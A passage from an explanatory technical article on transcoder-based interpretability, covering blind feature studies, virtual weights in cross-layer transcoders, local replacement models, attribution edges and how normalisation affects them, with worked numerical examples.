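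The paper's main example is feature 355. Of 12,800 prompts, 11 gave the feature an activation above 11, and the researchers picked one in which it reached 11.91 at token 37. They then searched this prompt for the earlier features and attention heads with the largest attributions. This search also used activations, and it produced a list of feature numbers and token positions, without any words.

To find out what those features meant, the researchers examined the fixed connections. Two layer 0 features contributed strongly at token 37, and their de-embeddings showed that both responded to semicolons. Layer 6 feature 11831 contributed at the same token, and its virtual weights from those two semicolon features were among its largest from layer 0. Token 37 was therefore probably a semicolon.

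They used the same approach for the earlier tokens, whose contributions came through attention heads. De-embeddings indicated a year at token 36 and an opening parenthesis at token 31. At token 35, the search had found another layer 6 feature, 21046. Two of its largest virtual weights came from layer 0 features whose top tokens were parts of Eastern European surnames, such as "kowski", and English surnames, such as "Burnett". The researchers concluded that feature 21046 responded to surnames. In the published version of the paper, Dunefsky and colleagues give the full pattern as an opening parenthesis, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon.

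They hypothesized that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second hidden prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed" and "Springer". They then looked at the texts on which feature 355 was most active, which did contain semicolons in citations. The first prompt turned out to include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

In that prompt, the search had also found layer 0 features for "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34. The year was at token 36, so token 35 was the comma, not the surname. Feature 21046 therefore seems to have been active on the comma just after the name. The layer 0 surname features with large virtual weights to it were presumably inactive there, and information about the name must have reached it from earlier tokens through attention. The virtual weights correctly indicated what the feature was about, but probably not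 how it became active on this text.

The researchers noticed that many of the top examples had a comma before the year, although their analysis never found a comma feature. They tested "(Leisman, 1976;" against "(Leisman 1976;" and got activations of 12.48 and 12.13, so the comma barely affects the feature. When they replaced all the preceding MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 4.86 and 4.91. The comma again made little difference, but both activations were only about 40 per cent of their original values.

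The other study under these rules, of feature 235, was less successful. The largest weights from layer 0 to its main source came from features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so the researchers guessed that it fired on past-tense synonyms of "to catch". But the top examples all contained forms of "caught" and no synonyms. As in the worked example, a positive weight may not be enough to make the target fire. The feature also distinguished "He was caught", with an activation of 19.97, from "He caught the ball", with 0.81. Replacing the earlier MLPs with transcoders narrowed the gap to 16.45 against 9.00.

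### The restricted studies

The blind rules have a weakness. Features in layer 0 often respond to a single token, so a researcher who knows which of them are active on a prompt, and looks up their de-embeddings, can reconstruct much of the hidden text. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran *restricted* studies, in which they could not use activations or attributions of layer 0 features. They still knew which features in higher layers mattered on a prompt. To link those features to words, they had to rely on fixed connections from layer 0, without knowing whether the layer 0 features were active. The paper's main text counts six restricted studies out of eight, but its appendix lists seven out of nine:

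| Feature | Final hypothesis | What the top examples showed | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1447 | The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing something, in general | Mostly a success |
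| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated…" | A feature of the local context | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general, such as chemistry and economics | Failure |

Feature 1447 was the simplest. Its largest attribution, about 3.5, came from a layer 7 feature at the same token, and the layer 0 feature with the top virtual weight to that layer 7 feature was one for "All". Nothing from earlier tokens contributed more than 0.23. For feature 6569, virtual weights to two of the main sources pointed to variants of "interview". Connections at earlier tokens pointed to "In" and "said", which suggested the phrase "said in an interview".

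Feature 479 was harder because most of its input came from earlier tokens through attention heads. On each of three prompts, virtual weights from layer 0 pointed to words such as "estimated". The researchers guessed phrases like "with an estimated annual revenue", and finally "with a total estimated…". Many of the strongest examples fit this pattern, but the weaker ones were often quite different. The study had used only prompts on which the feature was strongly active. The fixed connections do not themselves favour strong examples, but the researchers used these prompts to choose which connections to follow. Something similar may have happened with feature 9030, which covered several sciences although the hypothesis named only one.

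Four successes, one near-success and two failures are encouraging for a method that doesn't use the words themselves, but the test was small. It covered one layer of a small model, and the researchers judged their own guesses. One success was a correct prediction that a feature would be mostly uninterpretable. The studies also don't test virtual weights alone, since they used activations to choose the prompts and the higher-layer features in every case. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

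In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated the part that uses fixed connections with a method called WeightLens. For each target feature, WeightLens computes the virtual weights from every feature in each earlier layer and keeps only the outliers, using a cut-off of three standard deviations. It then takes the token descriptions of those source features, and the tokens that stand out in the target's own de-embedding, as candidate descriptions of the target. The cut-off is relative to the other weights into the same target, so the selection is unaffected by the target's scale but still depends on the lengths of the sources' decoder vectors.

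WeightLens then runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards those that do not activate the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues added this check because even outlying connections do not always hold across contexts. It would catch the mistake about feature 235, which did not respond to "captured" despite a strong connection. They report that the resulting descriptions match or exceed those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. WeightLens may find no valid description for a feature that depends on context, such as feature 479, and they then use a second method based on activations and attributions.

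## The sum over decoder vectors in a cross-layer transcoder

A feature in a single-layer transcoder has one decoder vector, so its virtual weight to a later feature is one dot product. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) usually has several decoder vectors and may write to the residual stream many times before a given target reads from it. Its virtual weight to that target is therefore a sum of dot products, and the target's layer determines which ones are included.

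### The architecture

The CLT of Ameisen and colleagues has one layer of features for each MLP layer of the model. Feature $i$ in layer $\ell_i$ has a single encoder vector $e_i$, and it reads the same stream as that layer's MLP. It has a separate decoder vector $d_i^{k}$ for every layer $k$ from its own to the last. Leaving out biases, the CLT computes

$$a_i = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(e_i \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell_i}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{k} = \sum_{i:\ \ell_i \le k} a_i\, d_i^{k}$$

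where $\hat{y}^{k}$ is the estimate of layer $k$'s MLP output. Features from layer $k$ and from every earlier layer contribute to it. A feature has only one activation at each token, and that number scales all its decoder vectors. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. A feature in the first of these has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature in the last has one.

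All the layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_{k} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{k} - y^{k} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert D_i \rVert\, a_i\right)$$

Here $y^k$ is the true MLP output, $D_i$ is the concatenation of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The tanh function rises quickly from 0 and then levels off at 1, so, as the blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* explains, the penalty depends mainly on whether a feature is active and much less on how active it is. A feature that writes to ten layers adds at most $\lambda$ to the loss on a token, while ten single-layer features that produce the same combined output could add up to $10\lambda$. The loss therefore favours using one feature for a computation that spans several layers.

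Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

### Which layers belong in the sum

Take a source $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$, at the same token position. When the target reads the stream, it contains the estimated MLP outputs of all the layers before $\ell_t$. The source has added $a_s d_s^{\ell}$ to each of those outputs from layer $\ell_s$ onward. Ignoring normalisation and attention heads as before, its attribution is still its activation times the virtual weight, which is now

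$$ w_{s \to t} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\ell}$$

The sum starts at the source's own layer. The source reads the stream before that layer's MLP output is added, and its first decoder vector is part of that output, so every later layer can read the vector. If the target is in the next layer, this vector gives the only term, so leaving it out would set every virtual weight between adjacent layers to zero. In a single-layer transcoder, a feature has only this decoder vector, and the formula reduces to $d_s \cdot e_t$.

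The sum ends at the layer before the target's because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP output is added. Anything the source writes to the MLP output of the target's layer or a later one is added too late for the target to read. For the same reason, two features in the same layer have no virtual weight between them.

Descriptions in words are often less precise than this. Ameisen and colleagues write that a feature's outgoing connections combine its effects at all the layers it writes to. That is true of the connections taken together, but any single connection uses only the layers before its target. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), similarly describes a connection as the sum of a feature's writes at several later layers, without saying where the sum stops. "Summed over all layers" is right only for a feature's direct effect on the model's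 output scores, because the unembedding matrix reads the stream after the last layer. Even that sum starts at the feature's own layer.

Descriptions of cross-layer transcoders are also inconsistent about the first layer a feature writes to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) give an equation in which only features from strictly earlier layers contribute to a layer's estimate. Taken literally, this would mean estimating the first MLP's output with only a constant. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated the method in 2025, say in one passage that a feature in layer $L$ writes from layer $L+1$ onward and in another that it needs decoder vectors from layer $L$ onward. Their pseudocode shows that the second version is correct, since it adds the current layer's activations to the list before estimating that layer's output.

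*One Nonlinearity Left* includes a short function that computes the weight with the correct limits, and tests it on a toy CLT with 8 layers, 96 features per layer and no attention heads, holding the normalisation factors fixed. Every pre-activation equalled the sum of the contributions to it to within about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. A sum that started or stopped at the wrong layer would have failed this check.

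### A source in layer 2 and a target in layer 5

Suppose the source is in layer 2 and the target in layer 5. The dot products of the target's encoder vector with the source's decoder vectors are 0.8 for layer 2, 0.5 for layer 3, $-0.9$ for layer 4 and 3.0 for layer 5. The virtual weight is

$$0.8 + 0.5 - 0.9 = 0.4$$

The sum excludes the 3.0 from layer 5, although it is the largest of the four values. A source activation of 2 therefore adds 0.8 to the target's pre-activation. Including layer 5 would give a weight of 3.4 and a contribution of 6.8.

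The same encoder vector would have a different virtual weight in a different layer:

| Layer of the target | Terms in the sum | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 + 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 + 3.0 | 3.4 |

So two features that read along the same direction can have very different connections to one source. This could not happen with single-layer transcoders, because the source writes a single vector that every later layer reads.

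The sum drops from 1.3 to 0.4 because in layer 4 the source cancels most of what it wrote earlier along this direction. The same activation scales all three terms, so they cancel in the same proportion on every text. The target takes a single dot product with the stream, which holds only the total, so the cancellation doesn't hide a direct influence. It did in the expanded weights of the image classifier, because those skipped over nonlinear functions. However, features in layer 4 read the stream while the 1.3 was still there. If some of them responded, they may have influenced the target indirectly, and the virtual weight leaves out that influence.

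The weight can't be computed from just one of the source's decoder vectors. In the example, the vector for layer 2 alone would give 0.8, twice the correct value, and the vector for layer 4 alone would give the wrong sign. In their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues change what a feature writes over a range of layers, because changing it at one layer alters only part of the feature's connection to a later feature. In the example, blocking only the write to layer 4 would raise the weight from 0.4 to 1.3, so a researcher who meant to weaken the source would strengthen its direct effect on the target.

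Rescaling works as it does for single-layer features, except that one factor must apply to all of a feature's decoder vectors, so setting each of them to length 1 would change what the CLT computes. A researcher can instead scale the joined vector $D_i$ to length 1, but the activation then no longer gives the length of what the feature has added to the stream. For example, two decoder vectors of length 0.71 add up to a vector of length 1.41 if they point the same way and to zero if they point in opposite directions, though $D_i$ has length 1 in both cases.

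Lindsey and colleagues tried a version of the CLT in which each feature uses one decoder vector for all layers. It worked well only when training could adjust each feature's strength separately for each layer. Even then, it did no better than another efficient design, which did not beat the full CLT. This is mild evidence that features benefit from writing in different directions at different layers, although the single-vector version also had fewer parameters.

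### Why one feature writes at many layers

Ameisen and colleagues wanted features of this kind because a model often repeats the same step. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should continue with "Denmark". With single-layer transcoders, they found a length-7 path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, a pattern they call *amplification*. In the CLT, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain, because a single Copenhagen feature there can write to all the layers where the single-layer transcoders needed a new one. This merging might misdescribe the original model.

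The researchers measured the effect by the average length of the paths from the input tokens to the output, giving more weight to paths with stronger connections. On a prompt with a capital-city analogy, the average was 2.3 steps for a CLT and 3.7 for single-layer transcoders, with 10 million features in each case. Both averages come from this one prompt, though *One Nonlinearity Left* quotes them as if they described the model in general. Ameisen and colleagues also compared path lengths over a set of ordinary prompts, and they count shorter paths among the most important advantages of CLTs.

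Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be interrupted by a missing feature. If the transcoders lack a feature for one step of a seven-step chain, a researcher tracing backwards from the output cannot get past that step. A CLT feature that covers all seven steps leaves fewer places where a feature could be missing.

One proposed reason for amplification is that the residual stream grows. Ameisen and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Turner, who observed that the length of the stream increases exponentially from layer to layer in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, which divides everything in it by a factor that grows with the stream. If the length increases by 20 per cent per layer, the stream is about 6.2 times as long after ten layers, so a vector written at the start is, after normalisation, less than a sixth of the size it was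 at first. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that models use this growth to make new information outweigh the old, so that no layer has to delete the old by writing its negative. A model that needs to keep some information readable would then have to write it repeatedly.

Ameisen and colleagues observed the same growth in their 18-layer model and report that repeated amplification occurs, though the purpose of the growth remains a conjecture. When a feature amplifies itself, its decoder vectors point in similar directions and their sum increases with the target's depth, but normalisation also divides the sum by a larger factor. When comparing virtual weights, a larger raw weight to a deeper target may therefore not mean a larger effect.

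Another possibility is that part of what an MLP does is linear. If the MLPs in later layers multiply a feature's vector by a fixed matrix, the extra decoder vectors of a CLT would only represent the results of this multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues could test this with *skip transcoders*, which are single-layer transcoders with an added matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output. A feature in a skip transcoder writes only to its own layer's output, and the matrices of later layers then carry its vector forward.

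To compare designs, they used the *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to the transcoders' errors. On GPT-2, skip transcoders scored no better than ordinary single-layer ones. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, they scored somewhat better, but the improvement was smaller than with CLTs. These results are evidence against the linear explanation, but they aren't decisive, because the researchers suspect that the added matrices also carry forward errors from earlier layers. They list what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model as an open question.

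### Computing the weights

A running sum is the simplest way to find all the virtual weights from one source. The sum starts as the source's decoder vector for its own layer, and multiplying it by the next layer's encoder matrix gives the weight to every feature in that layer. Adding the source's next decoder vector to the sum and multiplying by the following layer's encoder matrix gives the weights to that layer, and the process repeats up to the last layer. In the table above, the weights of 0.8, 1.3, 0.4 and 3.4 are the successive values of such a sum for one encoder vector.

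Computing all the weights into one target takes a dot product between its encoder vector and every decoder vector for the layers before it, then a sum of the results for each source. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model has 10 million features. With those features spread evenly over 17 layers, a target in the last layer requires about 80 million dot products, which give about 9.4 million weights, or about 19 megabytes at two bytes each.

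Storing the full table of roughly 47 trillion weights from earlier to later features would take about 94 terabytes, so a researcher would compute a single row or column when needed.

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes transcoders trained on the six-layer model Pythia-70M so that each feature depends on only a small set of earlier ones. A learned mask sets most virtual weights to zero, and training needs both the weights and the mask. With $F$ features per layer and $L$ layers, there are $F^2$ weights for each pair of layers and on the order of $L^2$ pairs, which the author considers prohibitive for large models.

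In a comment on the post, the author suggests computing only the weights between features that are active on the same token, since the others contribute nothing there. The 10-million-feature CLT has on average 88 active features per token, which leaves fewer than 4,000 pairs at a typical position. The disadvantage for the project is that the sparse version can no longer run by itself, because something else must first determine which features are active.

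Limiting the subject matter also helps. To study how the 18-layer model adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the 2,931 features that are prominent on such problems. These features form fewer than 4.3 million pairs, whose weights fit easily in memory.

### The cost of the extra decoder vectors

The virtual weights require few resources compared with the transcoder they come from. In a CLT with $L$ layers, each feature in the first layer has $L$ decoder vectors, each feature in the second has $L-1$, and so on. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors per feature. For a model with 17 MLP layers, a CLT therefore has 9 times as many decoder parameters as single-layer transcoders with the same number of features. For a model with 64, it has 32.5 times as many. The number of encoder parameters is the same.

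Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found that CLTs matched or outperformed single-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they need fewer features to reach a given performance. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar result on GPT-2 when they compared CLTs with 32,768 features per layer to single-layer transcoders with 131,072 per layer, which gave both about the same number of parameters. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, although the single-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

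The *incremental CLT*, mentioned earlier, saves memory by sharing decoder vectors. For example, feature number 7 in layer 2 and feature number 7 in layer 3 share one decoder vector for layer 4 and another for layer 5. The formula for the virtual weight still applies, and the sums become easier to compute. For each feature number, a researcher can keep running totals of the shared decoder vectors from the first layer onward, then subtract one total from another to get the sum between any two layers. In tests on GPT-2, incremental CLTs performed about as well as single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. Adding a skip matrix brought their performance close to that of full CLTs, a result the researchers were still investigating.

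### Open transcoders and code

Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues worked, has not released its training code, but others have written their own. In their replication, Lindsey and colleagues describe two open libraries that handle CLTs, Circuit Tracer and EleutherAI's Attribute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge, which trains CLTs and passes them to Circuit Tracer for analysis.

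Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, which took 17 hours on eight H100 processors with 300 million tokens of text. The model's residual stream has 2,048 entries, so the decoder vectors alone contain about 18 billion numbers, while the model itself has roughly one billion parameters. They report that their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in what they reconstruct. They believe theirs is the first open code to train CLTs on a language model of this size, though Lindsey and colleagues had already published results for CLTs on the same model.

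These libraries mainly produce graphs for single prompts. They hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed, carry each target feature's encoder vector backwards through the model, and take its dot products with the source's decoder vectors as they go. If only the direct path through the residual stream is included, the encoder vector doesn't change and the result is the sum above. Anyone with the encoder and decoder matrices can also compute that sum without running the model.

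The stored decoder vectors may need rescaling before they are summed. In the pseudocode of Lindsey and colleagues, the CLT normalises its input at each layer and reverses the normalisation on its output. If the output scale is a fixed number that differs between layers, each decoder vector has to be multiplied by its own layer's factor. In the example, factors of 1, 1 and 2 for layers 2 to 4 would turn the stored dot products of 0.8, 0.5 and $-0.9$ into contributions of 0.8, 0.5 and $-1.8$. The virtual weight would then be $-0.5$, so a researcher who summed the stored vectors directly would mistake an inhibiting connection for an exciting one.

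## When the virtual weight is exact

The formulas so far leave out attention heads, effects through other features and normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path by which a source can influence a target on a given text:

- On a *residual-direct path*, the source writes to the residual stream and the target reads it there, at the same token position.
- On an *attention-direct path*, one or more attention heads read what the source wrote, transform it and write the result to the stream that the target reads. No other feature takes part.
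- On an *indirect path*, what the source wrote changes the activation of another feature, which then affects the target.

The virtual weight describes only the residual-direct path. On any text, the source's activation times the virtual weight exactly equals the amount the source adds to the target's pre-activation along that path. This equality applies to the replacement model, which omits whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct from the original model.

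People often want the same product to mean more, and each stronger claim needs further conditions:

| What the product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is supposed to equal | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| The source's residual-direct contribution to the target's pre-activation | The stream is purely additive, source and target are at the same token position, and normalisation is absent or held fixed |
| The source's whole direct contribution | Also, no attention head carries the source's output to the target |
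| The fall in the target's pre-activation if someone removes the source | Also, no feature in between responds, and attention patterns and normalisation denominators stay the same |
| The fall in the target's activation | Also, the target is above its threshold with and without the source |

Contributions of opposite sign could also cancel and make a stronger claim true by accident, but that would hold only on particular texts.

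### An additive stream and a shared position

The derivation splits the stream into a sum of outputs, so it holds only if no layer between source and target changes the source's vector. Most current language models meet this condition. The original transformer design of 2017 does not, because it normalises the stream itself after each addition. In the earlier example, source A has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1.5 to target T, so it contributes 6. If two such normalisations divide the stream by 2 and by 5, only a tenth of A's vector reaches T, and the contribution falls to 0.6. The divisors depend on the text, so no fixed weight is correct for every text.

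The second condition is easy to forget because a virtual weight is defined for a pair of features, regardless of token position. Suppose A is active on a surname and T is active on the comma after it. The virtual weight is still 1.5, but A writes to the residual stream at the surname and T reads from the residual stream at the comma. The residual-direct contribution is therefore zero, and A can affect T only through an attention head. The surname features in the blind study of feature 355 were probably in this situation.

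### Heads that attend to their own position

An attention head can attend to its own position as well as to other tokens, so the virtual weight may not give the whole direct effect even at a single token.

Suppose a head between A and T reads A's decoder vector, $(2, 0, 1)$, at the token where both features are active, and maps it to $(-1, 0, 2)$. The dot product with T's encoder vector, $(1, 1, -0.5)$, is $-2$. If the head attends to its own position with weight 0.4, A contributes $4 \times 0.4 \times (-2) = -3.2$ through the head. The residual-direct contribution is still 6, but the whole direct contribution is 2.8. On a text where the attention weight is 0.9, the contribution through the head is $-7.2$ and the whole direct contribution is $-1.2$, so A inhibits T even though its virtual weight is positive.

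A language model's heads never take information from later positions, so a path that leaves a token can't return to it. The attention-direct paths between two features at one token therefore consist entirely of heads attending to their own position, and they matter little if those heads attend mostly to other positions. At the first token of a text, a head can attend only to its own position, so its attention weight is 1 and the contribution through the head in the example is $-8$.

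*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies transcoders to transformers that generate images, which lack this order. Every image patch and every word of the prompt can attend to every other, so information can leave a patch, pass through a word and return to the same patch.

### Features in between

An intermediate feature M can make the total effect differ from the direct one even if no head is involved. Say that the virtual weight from A to M is 1, the virtual weight from M to T is $-2$, and M has a threshold of 2. A's activation is 4 on both of these texts:

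| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| M's pre-activation from other sources | 1 | −3 |
| M's pre-activation with A | 5 | 1 |
| M's activation with A | 5 | 0 |
| M's activation without A | 0 | 0 |
| A's residual-direct contribution to T | 6 | 6 |
| Change in T's pre-activation if someone removes A | +4 | −6 |

On the first text, removing A removes its direct contribution of 6 to T, but also deactivates M, which had contributed $-10$. T's pre-activation therefore rises by 4. On the second text, M is inactive with or without A, so the total effect equals the direct effect.

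As with neurons, multiplying the two virtual weights doesn't give the indirect effect. Dunefsky and colleagues use this multiplication to trace a path through an active feature, and here their method gives $4 \times 1 \times (-2) = -8$. This is the correct figure for how much of M's contribution came from A. But removing A takes M below its threshold, so M also loses the 1 that came from other sources, and its full contribution of $-10$ disappears.

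### The local replacement model

For a single text, researchers can hold most of the troublesome quantities fixed by building a *local replacement model*, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does in two steps. First, they replace the MLPs with transcoders and, at each layer and token, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. This error term is a constant vector recorded on that text. Then they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values they had when the original model processed the text.

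The local replacement model has the same outputs as the original on that text. Its only remaining nonlinear functions are those that turn each feature's pre-activation into its activation. Ameisen and colleagues describe the model as a very large fully connected network that spans all the tokens and compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

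In practice, rounding can make the match slightly inexact. Mazur and colleagues substituted a local replacement model into a four-step image generator and compared the results with the original's on 512 prompts. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 1.0000 when they made the substitution at the last step and 0.985 when they made it at the first. They attribute the lower figure to small numerical errors that the later steps amplified.

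When attention patterns are frozen, a head still copies information from the positions it attended to, and the copy still changes if the source changes. A different source activation might also have made the head attend somewhere else, but the local replacement model leaves this out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the direct effects in this model are exact but do not include effects on attention patterns.

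### The edge formula

The contributions in a local replacement model form a graph, with an edge from each source to each target it affects directly. Let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be the token positions of source and target. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge as follows (written here with the vectors in the order in which information flows backwards, from target to source):

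$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^{\top}\, J_{(c_s,\, \ell) \to (c_t,\, \ell_t)}\; d_s^{\ell}$$

The new element is the *frozen Jacobian* $J$, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in what the target reads for a small change in the stream where the source writes. It is frozen because the calculation treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. Holding the MLP outputs constant blocks every indirect path. With single-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* writes the weight as the product of the decoder vector, the Jacobian and the encoder vector.

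The Jacobian looks opaque, but it is a sum over all the routes that the source's vector can take:

$$J = \sum_{p} \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \text{product of the steps on path } p$$

After a feature writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, the attention heads of layers $\ell + 1$ to $\ell_t$ come before the target. The target's own layer is included because its heads write to the stream before its MLP reads it. Each path therefore has $\ell_t - \ell$ steps, one per layer. At each step, the vector either stays in the stream or goes through a head $h$ from position $j$ to position $i$:

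$$\text{residual step: } I \qquad\qquad \text{attention step: } A^{h}_{ij}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. (The frozen normalisation factors, which multiply the attention steps and the target's reading, are left out for now.)

If source and target are at the same token, exactly one path for each decoder vector consists only of residual steps. Its product is $I$, and putting $I$ in place of $J$ gives

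$$a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t \cdot d_s^{\ell} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The residual-direct contribution comes from the path that consists only of residual steps, which exists only when source and target are at the same token. Every other path has at least one attention step, and so includes an attention weight that changes with the text. The matrix product in that step is fixed, so these connections can still be described partly in fixed terms.

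GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so at each layer a vector that stays at one token can go through any of the 12 or skip them all. Between a single-layer feature in layer 0 and one in layer 8, this gives $13^8$ paths at the same token, or about 816 million, and the virtual weight describes one of them. That path may still account for a substantial part of the connection, because a path through several heads multiplies several attention weights, which are often small. One backward pass from the target sums all the paths for every source without listing them, and subtracting the residual-direct contribution leaves the total for all attention-direct paths.

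The term "virtual weight" can be confusing because papers use it for different quantities. Mazur and colleagues use it for the whole factor that multiplies the source's activation, including the frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues use it for the fixed dot product and, in passing, for the weights of the local replacement model. The fixed dot product is the same for every input, but the factor that includes attention is specific to one text and one pair of positions.

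### Adding up the incoming edges

Since everything between the features is now linear, a target's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + b_{\text{eff}}$$

Besides features, the sources include the token embeddings and the transcoders' error terms. Ameisen and colleagues print this equation with only $w_{s \to t}$ inside the sum, but the total is correct only if each weight is multiplied by its source's activation, which is how they define an edge.

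Their equation also omits the constant term that Mazur and colleagues include. This term combines the target's bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, and the fixed shifts and biases in normalisation and attention. It is constant only for a given text, because attention heads also carry some of these biases, by an amount that depends on the attention pattern.

For target T, the full account on one text might look like this:

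| Source | Residual-direct | Attention-direct | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, same token | 6.0 | −3.2 | 2.8 |
| A feature at the previous token | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Token embedding, same token | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Error terms, same token | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | 0.5 |
| T's pre-activation | | | 5.5 |

The 6.0 in the first row comes from virtual weights. The other entries in that column come from the same kind of dot product, but with the embedding or the error vector in place of a decoder vector. Leaving out a row or column breaks the equality, so the sum is a useful check on code. Dunefsky and colleagues state the same equality for the full set of paths, including biases, assuming the transcoders make no errors. They suggest adding error terms where that assumption fails.

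The sum gives the target's pre-activation whether or not the target is active. Mazur and colleagues decompose the pre-activation because doing so can still show what kept an inactive feature below its threshold.

### What normalisation does to the weights

LayerNorm, the older way of normalising the stream, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned *gain*, and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, a common alternative, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both methods, only the division is a problem for virtual weights.

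Let $g$ be the vector of gains, $\beta$ the shift, $\bar{x}$ the mean and $\sigma(x)$ the denominator. If the target's transcoder takes its input after all these steps, the pre-activation is

$$h_t = e_t \cdot \left( g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta \right) + b_t = \frac{\tilde{e}_t \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + e_t \cdot \beta + b_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\tilde{e}_t$ is the *folded* encoder vector. To compute it, multiply the encoder vector by the gains, then subtract the mean of the resulting entries from each of them. (RMSNorm needs only the multiplication.) The virtual weight is then $d_s \cdot \tilde{e}_t$, which is still fixed, and the contribution has three factors:

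$$\text{residual-direct contribution} = \frac{a_s \left(d_s \cdot \tilde{e}_t\right)}{\sigma(x)}$$

Skipping the folding can change a virtual weight substantially. In the example, a gain of 2 in the first dimension and 1 in the others turns T's encoder vector into $(2, 1, -0.5)$, and under RMSNorm the virtual weight from A rises from 1.5 to 3.5. Under LayerNorm with all gains equal to 1, the encoder vector becomes $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$ and the virtual weight drops to 0. The example exaggerates the effect of removing the mean, because this removes one of only three dimensions, compared with one of 768 in a 768-dimensional stream.

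The denominator can't be folded, because it changes with the text and the token. Suppose three sources have the same activations on two texts, but the denominator is 10 on one and 20 on the other:

| Source | Activation × virtual weight | Contribution, denominator 10 | Contribution, denominator 20 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| Second | 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 30% |
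| Third | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 5 | 100% |

Every contribution halves, but the shares stay the same because the same denominator divides every contribution to the target. So even without the denominator, the virtual weights give the relative strength of two sources at one target. But they don't determine whether the target fires. With a threshold of 8 and no bias, this target is active on the first text and inactive on the second.

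Only residual-direct contributions keep the same shares relative to one another. The transcoder adds its biases after the division, so a bias of 1 makes up 1/11 of the pre-activation on the first text and 1/6 on the second. An attention-direct contribution is divided by another denominator each time a head reads the stream, so its size relative to a residual-direct contribution can change from text to text even if the attention weights don't.

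### How a source can change the denominator

Holding the denominator fixed is harmless when dividing an already computed pre-activation among its sources. It matters when predicting the effect of changing a source, because the source is part of the vector whose size determines the denominator.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and, for simplicity, normalization just divides it by its length. A source with the decoder vector $(1, 0)$ and an activation of 3 has written $(3, 0)$, and everything else has written $(0, 4)$, so the stream is $(3, 4)$ and its length is 5. A target that reads the first coordinate has a pre-activation of $3/5 = 0.6$. Doubling the source's activation changes the stream to $(6, 4)$, with a length of 7.21, and raises the pre-activation to only 0.83. It would have risen to 1.2 if the denominator had stayed at 5.

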